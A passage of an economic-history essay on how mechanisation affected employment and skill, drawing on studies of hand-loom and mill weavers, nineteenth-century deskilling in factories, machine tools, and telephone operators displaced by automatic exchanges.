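Some weavers could have moved to factory work and chose not to. By 1820 factory workers earned a quarter more than hand-loom weavers, and the gap was widening. Landes attributes the weavers' reluctance to obstinacy and a love of independence. According to the historian E. P. Thompson, they would have given up a household that worked together, could talk and sing at the loom, and decided when to eat. But there were only 11,000 factory weaving jobs in 1820, so reluctance can't explain why most of the 240,000 hand-loom weavers stayed at their looms.

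### Cloth, steel and cars in the United States

Over a longer period, mechanised weaving created many jobs. According to Bessen, labour productivity in the American cotton industry rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. On those two figures alone, the labour needed to make the cloth more than tripled. Most of the jobs later disappeared. Mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

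Faster machines do not explain the reversal, because productivity grew at about 3 per cent a year both when employment was rising and when it was falling. Demand changed instead. Bessen's estimates of its price elasticity, which he calls very rough, fall from well above 1 to almost nothing in cotton and in the two other industries he studied:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
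| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

At the first cotton figure, a one per cent gain in productivity raises employment by about 1.1 per cent, while at the last it lowers employment by about one per cent. The same pattern occurred in steel after American firms adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, and in cars after Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913. The steel industry employed more than 500,000 production workers in 1958 and 100,000 in 2011.

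Clothes followed the pattern Dupuit described for stone. According to Bessen, the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothes. When cloth became cheaper, people bought a second set and a third. By the mid-twentieth century most people had full closets, and if they bought more cloth at all, it was for curtains and upholstery.

The model expresses this with a distribution of uses. Let F(p) be the share of all possible uses of cloth that are worth less to buyers than the price p. They buy cloth for the remaining share, 1 − F(p). If f(p) is the density of uses worth exactly p, and wages stay fixed, the elasticity is

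ε = p · f(p) / (1 − F(p)).

The elasticity of demand compares the new uses that a small price cut makes worthwhile with the uses that buyers have already met. Suppose people buy 5 yards of cloth a year, and a price cut of 1 per cent leads them to buy another 0.1 yards. Purchases rise by 2 per cent, so the elasticity is 2. If they already buy 50 yards, the same extra 0.1 yards is a rise of only 0.2 per cent, so the elasticity is 0.2. Bessen proves that, for several common distributions, the elasticity is above 1 at high enough prices and below 1 at low enough ones, so the inverted U does not depend on assuming an exponential distribution.

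The version Bessen fits to the data assumes a lognormal distribution and follows consumption per person very closely in all three industries. This close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because consumption rose and then levelled off, and many S-shaped curves with three adjustable numbers would follow that pattern well.

### Trade, income and the choice of industries

Foreign competition is the obvious rival explanation for the decline. American textile mills lost 334,000 production jobs between 1950 and 2011. Bessen attributes 71 per cent of the loss to productivity growing faster than demand, and the rest to trade, recession and possibly changing tastes. In steel, productivity accounts for 80 per cent of the jobs lost since 1950. But productivity accounts for only 35 per cent of the textile losses between 1995 and 2011. Most of those later losses came from the collapse of American clothing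 makers, who had been the mills' customers. Satisfied demand therefore explains the mills' long decline better than it explains the losses after 1995.

The effect of income is harder to separate from that of price. Bessen argues that price mattered more, because American income per head rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011 while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold. But in his model the price of cloth is the wage divided by output per worker. If wages rose about as fast as income, the real price would have fallen only about 27-fold, and higher incomes would account for roughly as much of the change as cheaper cloth. Bessen gives a much larger fall in price, about a thousandfold, which is hard to reconcile with the model. The elasticities are best read as measuring how demand responded as the hours of work needed to buy cloth fell, whether because cloth was cheaper or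 because buyers earned more. Bessen also acknowledges that surges in demand may bias the estimates for cotton and cars, and says he aims to predict employment accurately.

Population growth also helped the mills, because employment could increase even when purchases per person did not quite keep up with productivity. The mills also gained customers among farm families, who had made much of their own cloth. Bessen includes estimates of homemade cotton in his early figures, but families also made wool and linen. A family that stopped weaving linen and bought cotton added to cotton consumption without using more cloth, so some of the new mill jobs replaced unpaid work at home.

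The choice of industries also matters, because cloth, steel and cars all found enormous markets, and an industry that never did would be less likely to attract a study covering a century. In nineteenth-century farming, by comparison, labour productivity in corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3 to 2.6 per cent a year, not much slower than in cotton, yet agriculture's share of American employment fell.

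Bessen also tests the idea on computers, using American industries from 1984 to 2007. If demand for manufactured goods was closer to being met than demand for other goods and services, computers should have eliminated more jobs in manufacturing. An average level of computer use was associated with employment falling by about 3 per cent a year in manufacturing and growing by about 1 per cent a year in other industries. When Bessen allows for each industry's long-run growth rate, computer use is associated with job losses in both groups, though the losses are still larger in manufacturing. This supports the prediction that manufacturing would do worse, but not the claim that other industries gain jobs.

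### Learning to run three looms

Factory weaving appears to have taken skill, even though mills hired young women with no experience of it. Bessen used the Lawrence Company's monthly payroll records for one room of 144 power looms in Lowell between 1833 and 1855. A new weaver produced very little at first, because she was slow to mend threads and missed faults until they had done damage. She improved quickly, then more slowly, over six months or longer.

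The mill lost 2,783 yards of cloth in training someone on two looms and 10,502 yards in training someone on three. By Bessen's figures for a working year, those losses equal about a tenth of a year's output from two looms and a quarter of a year's output from three.

In 1842, during a depression, the Lowell mills moved their weavers from two looms to three. Even experienced weavers could not keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15 per cent. It took roughly a year and a half to return to the old speed. The machines had not changed, and the company kept them until 1867. Output per weaver grew by 2.9 per cent a year between 1835 and 1855. Bessen attributes at most 0.3 percentage points of this to inventions and other improvements, and about 0.1 to the ordinary substitution of looms for labour as wages rose. He thinks most of the remaining growth came from what the weavers learned.

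Some historians have argued that the mills simply forced the women to work harder. Bessen replies that weavers had the strongest incentive to hurry in June and July of 1842, when they had a third loom and the company had not yet cut the rate per piece. Output per weaver did not clearly rise until early 1844. This timing fits learning better than harder work, although the weavers may also have worked harder. These twenty years also had unusually few new inventions. Bessen credits learning with about a third of the growth in output per weaver over the whole century.

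The mills had reason to wait until 1842, because by then cloth had become cheaper relative to wages, so the yards lost in training cost them less, and weavers had begun to stay longer. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, found that the earlier weavers were mostly literate farm girls from New England who came for a limited time. Afterwards the mills increasingly hired local residents, including Irish immigrants who could not read. Although literate women learned faster, local women stayed longer. A measure of skill based on schooling would have shown a decline while weavers were learning to handle more machines.

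It is less certain whether mechanisation deskilled weaving overall. Acemoglu and Johnson say it did, because women and children with less skill replaced experienced men. Bessen argues in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* that it removed some skills and made the remaining ones more valuable. His evidence is more direct, since he measured how long new mill weavers took to become good at the work. It shows that mill weaving was skilled work and became more so. But there is no comparable record of how long hand-loom weavers took to learn, so we can't conclude from it that mill weavers had more expertise than the people they replaced.

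### The wait for higher pay

The mill weavers' new skill did little to raise their wages at first. At the Lawrence Company, output per weaver rose by about 80 per cent between 1835 and 1855, while hourly pay rose by 9.6 per cent. The pay of unskilled American men rose by 23 per cent over the same period. In Britain, average weekly pay in the cotton factories was 121 pence in 1806 and 124 in 1820, and a chart in Knowable Magazine shows it at around 120 in 1846. Acemoglu and Johnson find little increase in the real pay of British cotton factory workers between about 1820 and 1850.

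The growth of British wages in general is more disputed. Real wages rose by 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851 according to the economist Gregory Clark's figures, but by 25 per cent according to Allen's, mostly because the two use different prices for food and other goods. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index, but their findings about cotton workers hold with either.

One likely reason for the lag is that the skill was not scarce, though it was expensive to teach. The mills paid much of the cost of training, and a newcomer with no schooling could become competent within about a year, so the need for experience did not keep people out of the job as a long apprenticeship would have. In Britain the employers also had more power. Factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire workers who had left one another's mills, the law prevented workers from bargaining together, and before 1832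 fewer than one man in ten could vote. Acemoglu and Johnson date broader gains from about 1850, when railways and heavy industry were creating new kinds of work, and also link them to the later growth of trade unions and voting rights. By 1850 only 40,000 hand-loom weavers remained.

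## Craftsmen and factories: what steam power and machine tools did to skill

Nobody recorded how long hand-loom weavers took to learn their trade, so it is hard to say how much skill weaving lost in the factory. There are better records for many other American trades, because in the 1890s federal officials listed the operations needed to make several hundred products, both by hand and in a modern factory, and noted who did each one. Their lists show a large loss of skill on the workshop floor and suggest that machines were only part of the cause.

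### Shoemaking in pieces

A shoemaker who worked alone cut the leather, stitched the upper, stretched it over a wooden form called a last, sewed on the sole and finished the edges. Learning all of this took years. In the early nineteenth century, merchants in Massachusetts began to divide the work. They had the leather cut in a central shop, sent the pieces to women who stitched the uppers at home, and paid men in small workshops to attach the soles. Someone who only stitched uppers never had to learn how to stretch them over a last. *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (Goldin and Katz, 1998) cites research by Kenneth Sokoloff finding that some of the early deskilling in shoemaking took little capital and no machinery.

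Machines came later, one operation at a time. Sewing machines took over the uppers in the 1850s, and the McKay machine began stitching soles in the 1860s. Lasting stayed a hand craft longer because the worker had to feel how far each piece of leather would stretch. Jan Matzeliger, who worked in a shoe factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, patented a machine for it in 1883.

The officials' list of products included 100 pairs of men's laced calfskin shoes. A single shoemaker working by hand did every step. In the factory, even cutting out the linings was a separate job, which a person could learn without knowing how to make a shoe.

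Factories also needed kinds of workers that a lone craftsman did not. Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, describe a sewing-machine factory from the same investigation. Three of its 57 workers were machinists, who made dies and maintained the machinery for $2.50 a day. The engineer earned $3 and the foreman $3.50. These were among the best-paid jobs in the plant, but there were only five of them. Factories needed office workers too, to keep track of staff, materials and revenue and to find buyers in distant towns, whereas a master craftsman with local customers could keep rough accounts.

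### Machines or the division of labour?

Congress ordered an investigation of how machinery affected the productivity of labour, and the US Department of Labor published the results in 1899 as *Hand and Machine Labor*. The department's agents began with factories that used the latest methods, then looked for people who made the same products the old way. About a quarter of the accounts of hand production came from rural workshops near the factories. For most of the others, the agents had to track down employers or workmen who remembered the old methods. One account goes back to 1813.

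In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024) matched 4,398 operations, or small groups of operations, across hand and factory production of 550 manufactured products. They sorted the workers' job titles by skill. In the average operation, skilled manual workers did 43 per cent of the work in hand production and 12 per cent in the factory. The share done by semi-skilled operatives rose from 51 to 83 per cent. Factories relied less on skilled labour than workshops did in 36 per cent of the operations, and relied more on it in very few.

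Powered machinery probably did not cause all of this, because craftsmen also lost many of the operations that factories still did without power. Skilled workers' share fell from 44 to 8 per cent in operations that used power, and from 42 to 18 per cent in those that did not.

That comparison could still mislead, because factory owners chose which operations to mechanise. Atack and colleagues therefore asked a member of their team who knew the history of technology to sort the verbs in the officials' descriptions. Machines of the period could do some of the actions, such as cutting and stitching, but not others, such as overseeing and marking. The expert did this without looking at which factories had used power. Using only the differences in mechanisation that the verbs predict, they estimate that power made an operation about 10 percentage points more likely to lose skill. Since 55 per cent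 of the factory operations used power, machinery explains

0.101 × 0.553 ≈ 0.056

of the 0.357 of operations that lost skill, or about 16 per cent of the total. Even this may be too high. Cutting might be easier than overseeing to hand to a newcomer whether or not a machine is involved, in which case the verbs would pick up more than the effect of power.

The division of labour seems to matter more than powered machinery. The average worker did 49 per cent of a product's operations in the hand workshops and 9 per cent in the factories. Atack and colleagues find that this difference accounts for about 46 per cent of the deskilling, larger production runs for 17 per cent and powered machinery for only 8 per cent. They do not claim that the figures for the division of labour and production runs are causal, and the three factors are hard to separate. A machine that a newcomer can learn quickly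 makes it cheaper to give each person a narrow job, so some of the effect of dividing the work may be due to the machine.

Deskilling here is measured by job title, so cutting out a lining counted as skilled work when a shoemaker did it but semi-skilled when a factory operative did. Yet the cutting may never have been difficult. The shoemaker did it because one person made the whole shoe, and by splitting the job, an employer could stop paying a craftsman's wage for the easy parts. Job titles can also hide skill that factory workers gained, as with the Lowell weavers who needed months to learn to run their looms.

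In the study, a factory operation took on average 17 per cent of the time that it took by hand. With operations weighted by how long they took, skilled workers' share of the time fell from 36 per cent by hand to 16 per cent in the factory. Together, these figures imply that each product needed only 7 or 8 per cent as much skilled labour as before, so sales would have had to rise about thirteenfold to provide the same number of skilled hours. This is a rough calculation from two averages, and the officials deliberately chose the most advanced factories, but it shows why a growing industry could still have much less work for its craftsmen.

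The calculation leaves out some of the new skilled jobs because Atack and colleagues compare only operations that existed under both methods. Clerks and managers hardly appear either, because the officials were timing production.

### Fewer craftsmen per factory, more skilled jobs overall

Katz and Margo counted these other jobs by using census records to estimate the occupations of American workers aged ten and over from 1850 to 1910. Their estimates include children and enslaved people, whose work the census recorded poorly or not at all. The table shows each occupational group's percentage of the workforce.

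| Group | Manufacturing, 1850 | Manufacturing, 1910 | Whole economy, 1850 | Whole economy, 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar workers | 3.1 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 |
| Skilled manual workers | 39.4 | 22.8 | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| Operatives, labourers and service workers | 57.5 | 65.4 | 28.7 | 37.9 |
| Farmers and farm supervisors | – | – | 23.9 | 16.6 |
| Farm labourers | – | – | 28.8 | 13.9 |

Craftsmen became a much smaller share of manufacturing workers as jobs grew for clerks and managers above them and operatives below them. In the economy as a whole, however, the share of skilled manual workers dipped to 9 per cent in 1880 and then recovered, because manufacturing was growing and still employed more craftsmen than most other industries, and because expanding cities needed builders.

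The number of skilled manual workers in manufacturing rose between 1850 and 1910, even though their share of manufacturing employment fell. Total employment in manufacturing needed to grow by only 73 per cent to offset the falling share, and it grew several times over. These totals are a poor guide to what happened to shoemakers, though, because they combine shrinking trades with growing ones.

The number of white-collar workers grew, and Katz and Margo find that their pay also rose modestly relative to that of other workers between 1820 and 1880. This suggests that employers wanted more white-collar workers than the labour market was supplying.

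Census records from individual workplaces also support the idea that steam power was not the main cause of deskilling. Katz and Margo use the share of women or children in a workforce as a stand-in for less skilled labour. From 1850 to 1880, this share was larger in workplaces with steam engines, but those workplaces were also larger. Among workplaces of the same size, the share was slightly smaller in those with steam. One likely reason is that engines needed skilled people to install and maintain them. This measure of skill is imperfect, however, especially in textile mills.

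English counties with more steam engines also tended to have more skilled work. De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf (2019), in *Human Capital Formation During the First Industrial Revolution*, compared the number of steam engines installed by 1800 with the occupations of about 2.6 million fathers recorded in baptism registers from 1813 to 1820. They classed labourers as unskilled, weavers as lower-skilled, carpenters as medium-skilled and engineers as highly skilled.

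Industry might have grown where workers were already skilled, so researchers used geology to isolate the effect of steam. Engines burned coal, and coal lies near rock from the Carboniferous period. The share of such rock in a county explains 46 per cent of the variation in engines per person, but has no significant relationship with schools, apprenticeships or population density before industrialisation. The researchers estimate that an increase from zero to 0.44 engines per 1,000 people, the level in the West Riding of Yorkshire, cut the share of unskilled men by 13 percentage points. The average share of unskilled men across counties was 42 per cent.

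The same increase in engines, however, reduced the number of primary schools per person by 64 per cent and widened the literacy gap between men and women. As with the Lowell weavers, schooling would have been a misleading measure of skill at work.

Coal also provided jobs in mining and cheap heat for metalworking, so some of the effect measured by the geological method may be due to coal itself rather than steam. The registers also leave out the occupations of women and children, who did much of the low-paid work in cotton mills, so the true fall in unskilled work was probably smaller than the registers show.

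Even so, the English results are compatible with the American study. In an article for VoxEU, de Pleijt and colleagues suggest that unskilled farm workers moved up into skilled industrial jobs. Atack and colleagues compared craftsmen with the factory operatives who did the same tasks. If an operative has more skill than a farm labourer but less than a shoemaker, skill in a county can rise as farm workers enter factories, even while it falls in the old crafts. The baptism registers cannot confirm that farm workers made this move, because they were used to compare counties, not to follow people from job to job.

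### When machinery began to favour education

Economists call it capital-skill complementarity when investment in equipment raises the demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. Goldin and Katz argue that this became the usual pattern in American manufacturing only in the early twentieth century, and that it depended on the kind of equipment.

Their model divides manufacturing into two stages. Skilled workers install and maintain the equipment, and unskilled workers use it to make the product. Let K* be the amount of working equipment, which takes skilled labour and raw capital in fixed proportions, and let U be unskilled labour. Output is

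Q = γ · U^α · (K*)^(1 − α),

where γ is the general level of the technology and α is the share of total costs that goes to unskilled labour. If skilled wages make up a share s of the cost of working equipment, then for each dollar that a firm spends on unskilled labour, it spends

s · (1 − α) / α

dollars on skilled labour.

A craft workshop has a low α. Its s is high because craftsmen use few tools for the amount of work they do. The factory lowers s and raises α, so demand shifts towards unskilled workers. Continuous-process production, in which raw material enters a line of machinery and comes out as flour, soap or cigarettes, brings α back down but leaves s at its factory level, so demand shifts back towards skilled workers.

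In an invented example, s is 0.8 and α is 0.2 in the workshop, s is 0.25 and α is 0.6 in the factory, and s is 0.25 and α is 0.3 in the continuous process. For each dollar of unskilled wages, the workshop then spends $3.20 on skilled labour, the factory spends 17 cents and the continuous process spends 58 cents.

However, the formula gives a ratio, and a ratio can rise because unskilled jobs disappear. If a cigarette machine replaces 50 hand rollers and needs two mechanics, the factory's workforce becomes much more skilled on average, but there are only two skilled jobs. Those jobs may not last. Goldin and Katz quote a 1940 study's observation that as machines became more reliable, they needed fewer of the machinists who had looked after the early models.

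Electricity had a similar effect to continuous processes. Electric motors supplied 23 per cent of the power in American manufacturing in 1909 and 77 per cent in 1929. They drove cranes and conveyors that replaced men who carried materials by hand, and common labourers fell from 24 per cent of manufacturing workers in 1910 to 14 per cent in 1940.

To see whether the remaining workers were better educated, Goldin and Katz used the 1940 census, the first national one to ask about schooling. Among male manual workers aged 18 to 34 in manufacturing, 28 per cent had finished high school. The share was 43 per cent in both oil refining and dairy products, 23 per cent in footwear and 11 per cent in cotton. Industries that had used more machinery per worker, or bought more of their power as electricity, tended to have better-educated workers. An 18-point higher share of power from purchased electricity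 went with a 3.6-point higher share of high-school graduates, after adjusting for differences such as workers' ages and where they lived.

This is a correlation, and Goldin and Katz acknowledge that they have no firm evidence of its cause. Industries that bought electricity may have had newer factories. Schooling is also an inconsistent measure of skill over time. Before high schools spread, able machinists learned algebra and technical drawing at work, so part of the rise in education was training that had moved from the factory to the classroom. Still, employers paid more for schooling. Among young manual workers in 1939, each extra year of school went with about 8 per cent higher earnings.

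Gray (2013), in *Taking technology to task*, finds that electricity raised demand for clerical, numerical and planning skills relative to manual ones, and reduced relative demand for mid-skill jobs that depended on dexterity. Demand for a craftsman with good hands and little schooling could therefore fall twice, first when factories divided his work into simpler tasks and again when they adopted electricity.

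### Did managers choose machines for control?

So far, employers appear to have adopted whatever method was cheapest, but Braverman thought they also wanted control of the work. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces this argument to Karl Marx. An employer who buys a worker's time still has to get work out of it. If only the worker knows how to do the job, the worker can largely decide how fast it goes. Managers therefore try to take over the planning and leave workers to carry out short, prescribed steps. The American engineer Frederick Taylor made this a system by timing each movement and dictating the best method. A worker who knows only one step is cheaper to employ, easier to replace and less able to bargain.

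The 1899 study fits Braverman's view in one respect, since so much skill disappeared from operations that did not use powered machinery. But even employers who cared only about cost had reason to divide the work. Atack and colleagues point to railways and other transport improvements, which opened larger markets and made it profitable to employ many specialists.

Other writers in Braverman's tradition doubted that managers had to deskill workers to control them. Andrew Friedman argued that managers often give workers some freedom because they need the workers' judgement and cooperation. Richard Edwards showed that large firms could also control workers through rules and promotion ladders. Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where workers made a game of beating their production quotas, and so worked hard without constant supervision. Critics also accused Braverman of treating workers as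 passive and of romanticising the old crafts.

The two motives are difficult to tell apart because less skilled workers are usually also paid less. A better test is a choice between two machines that do the same job but leave different people in charge. The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that machine tools offered such a choice.

A machine tool, such as a lathe, cuts metal into shape. Traditionally a machinist read the drawing, planned the cuts and guided the tool. In the late 1940s engineers had two ways to automate this work. With record-playback, the machine recorded the movements as a skilled machinist made the first part by hand, then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements in an office and stored them as numbers on tape, which was supposed to make the machinist's skill unnecessary. The US Air Force paid for the development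 of numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and industry largely abandoned record-playback. Noble argued that the military's priorities and managers' desire for control over the shop floor both helped decide the outcome.

Numerical control did have a technical advantage, however, at least for the aircraft parts with complicated curves that the Air Force wanted, because a machinist cannot record a shape that is too difficult to cut by hand. Managers may well have wanted to remove the machinist's skill, but Noble's own account shows that they did not get all the control they hoped for. Tools wore down, metal varied and programs contained mistakes, so factories still needed a skilled person at the machine who knew when to step in.

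*Automation After the Assembly Line* (Leah Boustan, Jiwon Choi and David Clingingsmith, 2022) compared American industries from the 1970s onwards, as computers took over the control of these tools. Some kinds of machine tool were computerised sooner than others, so an industry's earlier mix of tools predicted how exposed it was to the change. The more exposed industries invested more and raised their labour productivity. Their total employment grew, with gains for college graduates and losses for less educated workers and routine tasks. Unionised jobs grew the most, which does not fit well with the view that computerised tools mainly served to weaken organised workers. Managers may still have intended that, since a machine chosen to control workers could also increase sales and create jobs.

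The machinists' case also shows how a trade can lose skill while demand for skill rises around it. Some of what the machinist knew moves into a program, and the employer then needs people who can write the program, maintain the equipment and manage a larger business. These jobs may need more training than the machinist's old job, and of a different kind. Boustan and colleagues found that in the places most exposed to computerised tools, people went back to school and community colleges expanded the relevant courses. Shoemakers in the 1880s had few such options for retraining. Atack and colleagues note that the operative who took over a craftsman's task was usually a different person, and making shoes did little to prepare a craftsman for new factory jobs such as keeping accounts.

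## Telephone operators and the automatic exchange

Local telephone operators could lose most of their work to machines in a few minutes, on a date that newspapers had announced, whereas shoemakers and machinists lost theirs one operation at a time. American cities switched to dial telephones at different times, so researchers can compare cities that had switched with similar cities that had not. They can also trace what individual operators were doing ten years later.

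### The work at the switchboard

Early telephones had no dials. When a caller lifted the receiver, a light came on at the local exchange and an operator asked for the number. Sometimes she could connect the two lines by plugging a wire into the switchboard, but more often she passed the call to a colleague, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. The operator who answered also timed calls and wrote out the billing tickets. The economists Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2023) that at busy times an operator who answered callers might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour, and one who completed connections might handle 800 to 1,000.

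Most operators worked for AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network through regional companies. By the early 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer. In 1920 about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women were operators, and the company hired no Black operators until after 1940.

Operating a switchboard took some skill. Employers wanted high-school graduates with quick hands, clear handwriting, good arithmetic and patience with irritable customers, and the job paid about as much as typing. But up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so AT&T must have been able to train newcomers fairly quickly.

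Dial telephones let callers connect their own calls. Turning the dial sent electrical signals to the exchange, where they moved a series of switches to connect the two lines. In 1917 AT&T's engineers expected this to reduce the number of operators needed in large cities by 70 to 80 per cent. Operators still had to look up numbers, handle emergencies and serve callers without dial telephones. They also connected long-distance and collect calls, according to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering history website. This work was harder than connecting local calls, so exchanges kept more of their experienced operators. The change resembles the pattern Autor and Thompson found, in which automating an occupation's simpler tasks leaves fewer but more expert workers.

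The new equipment also needed mechanics and engineers, but these jobs were few and men held nearly all of them. Electrical engineers rose from 0.8 per cent of urban telephone workers in 1920 to 3 per cent in 1940, when operators still made up 55 per cent.

### Why conversion took sixty years

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, as Price recounts in *Goodbye, Operator* (2019). But AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It kept its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, until 1978.

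Early automatic equipment was no cheaper or better than operators, and replacing operators also meant changing much of the business. Callers asked for an exchange by name, and nobody could dial a name until AT&T put letters beside the numbers on the dial. The company also had to replace telephones and directories, find new ways to bill calls and handle emergencies, and get regulators' approval. Preparing one exchange usually took two or three years.

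AT&T began with large cities because manual switching was most difficult there. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 499,500 for 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. In a large city, a call also passed through more operators. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore assume that the cost of manual service rises with the square of the number of subscribers. If dialling cuts the cost per possible connection from c to c′, it saves about

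(c − c′) · N² / 2,

so a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much.

This probably exaggerates the advantage of large cities, since nobody calls every possible number. The industry employed 15.5 people per million calls in 1902 and 12 in 1917, before AT&T began to automate, even though the number of telephones had grown nearly fivefold. Still, the largest cities converted first. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly converted, compared with 31 per cent of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7 per cent of smaller ones.

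### More operators, fewer beginners

The total number of operators nationwide kept growing while the first cities converted. The table gives census counts from *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024). The middle column shows the paper's totals multiplied by the percentage of operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25.

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Young, white, American-born women among them | Operators in other industries |
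|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 52,000 | 2,400 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 92,000 | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 108,000 | 23,000 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 42,000 | 41,000 |

Suppose people make N local calls and dial a share d of them. If each manual call takes a hours of operators' time, and long-distance calls and other services take H hours in total, the work for operators is

(1 − d) · a · N + H.

In 1930, 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones had dials. If they accounted for 32 per cent of local calls, calls had to grow by 47 per cent to keep the amount of manual work the same. Americans made 45 per cent more calls in 1927 than in 1917, so growth could make up for most of the loss even without extra long-distance work. By 1940, 60 per cent of telephones had dials, and calls would have had to grow to two and a half times their original number, but they grew by only 6 per cent between 1927 and 1937.

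Hotels, hospitals and large firms also hired operators for their own switchboards. When these are included, the number of operators fell by only 5 per cent in the 1930s, and it later rose again. ETHW puts the peak at more than 350,000 at AT&T alone in the late 1940s. The Telecommunications History Group's *Operator Photographs* puts the number of women operators at more than 250,000 in 1946, including those who worked for other businesses. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both are well above the 194,000 operators in 1940.

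Beginners fared much worse than these totals suggest. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of young, white, American-born women working as telephone company operators fell by about 60 per cent, while the number of other telephone company operators rose from 74,000 to 110,000. Companies with dial exchanges kept experienced women for the harder calls, and women with jobs may have been slower to leave them during the Depression. A girl leaving school in 1940 had much less chance of becoming an operator than one leaving in 1920, although the occupation was larger.

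### The next generation

To isolate the effect of dialling, Feigenbaum and Gross collected conversion dates from an AT&T list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because a city of that size usually switched all at once. Of these, 261 switched before the 1940 census. Using complete census records from 1910 to 1940, they compared the change in cities that switched with the change over the same years in cities that did not:

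effect = (after − before, where the city switched) − (after − before, where it did not).

This comparison works only if the two groups of cities would otherwise have changed in the same way. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so the researchers adjust for population. After that adjustment, young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups before the switch. The timing was also partly accidental. In Massachusetts, Lawrence switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939.

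The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city switched, and it did not recover. Operators' share of young working women fell by about 1.5 percentage points. Because turnover was high, that figure greatly understates how many women lost the chance to do the job. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14 per cent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some time.

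Yet the share of young women with jobs barely changed. The table shows, in percentage points, how the jobs of young, white, American-born working women shifted after a city switched to an automatic exchange.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
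| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Sales clerks | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Other office clerks | −0.21 | −0.31 |

The changes for beauty parlour workers, sales clerks and other office clerks are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the rise in secretarial work among the younger group is borderline. For women in their early twenties, secretarial jobs, which paid about as much as operator jobs, made up for nearly half of the loss in operator work. Younger women more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less. Across all working women aged 16 to 20, the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 per cent.

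The finding that employment did not fall is also imprecise. The lost operator jobs had employed 0.66 per cent of all young women in these cities. The estimated change in the share working is +0.03 percentage points with a standard error of 0.43, so the 95 per cent range is about −0.8 to +0.9. The best estimate is almost no change, but the range includes a fall as large as the whole loss of operator jobs. The researchers also count anyone in the labour force who reported an occupation as working. That could include a woman looking for a job who gave her usual trade, so the measure could miss a rise in unemployment.

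### The women who already had the job

A count of women aged 16 to 25 leaves out many of the operators the machines displaced. If a city switched in 1924, a 24-year-old operator would be about 30 by the 1930 census, so the employment rate for the younger group would be the same whether she had found a better job or never worked again.

Operators are difficult to follow from one census to the next because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their relatives' family trees. A descendant who knows an operator's married name can connect her records from before and after the wedding. They linked about 27,000 operators, roughly one in six, from the 1920 or 1930 census to the next one. They compared these women with working neighbours of similar age and family circumstances, both in cities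 that switched to automatic exchanges and in cities that did not.

Ten years later, operators from cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operating a switchboard for a telephone company, a drop of about a third. They were about 4 points less likely to be working at all, and about 7 points less likely if they had been over 25 at the start. Few had moved to another job in the telephone industry or to a private switchboard. Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and they were typically in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than the ones they would otherwise have had.

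These averages include many women who would have stopped working anyway. Women often worked as operators for only a short time before marriage, but operating was also one of the few jobs open to them that could become a career. For a woman who had planned to stay, the loss was probably much larger than the average.

The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18, and 33 had found work elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in offices and seven at private switchboards. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work elsewhere were unemployed first and earned less in their new jobs. The bureau published its report in 1933, so the Depression may account for some of this hardship.

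The linked records may understate the damage. People usually build family trees for their own ancestors, so a woman who never had children is less likely to appear in them, and she may have depended on the job for longer. The researchers weight their results to correct for differences in age, marital status and other characteristics, but they can't adjust for everything that happened to a woman later. The pay figures also rely on typical earnings in each occupation, so they miss pay cuts for women who kept the same kind of job.

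### Where the other jobs came from

Office work was growing across the country, in cities with and without dial telephones. About 20 per cent of women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly half did by 1950. This growth gave young women an alternative that the hand-loom weavers never had. But the national trend does not explain why secretarial work grew more in cities that had switched to dial.

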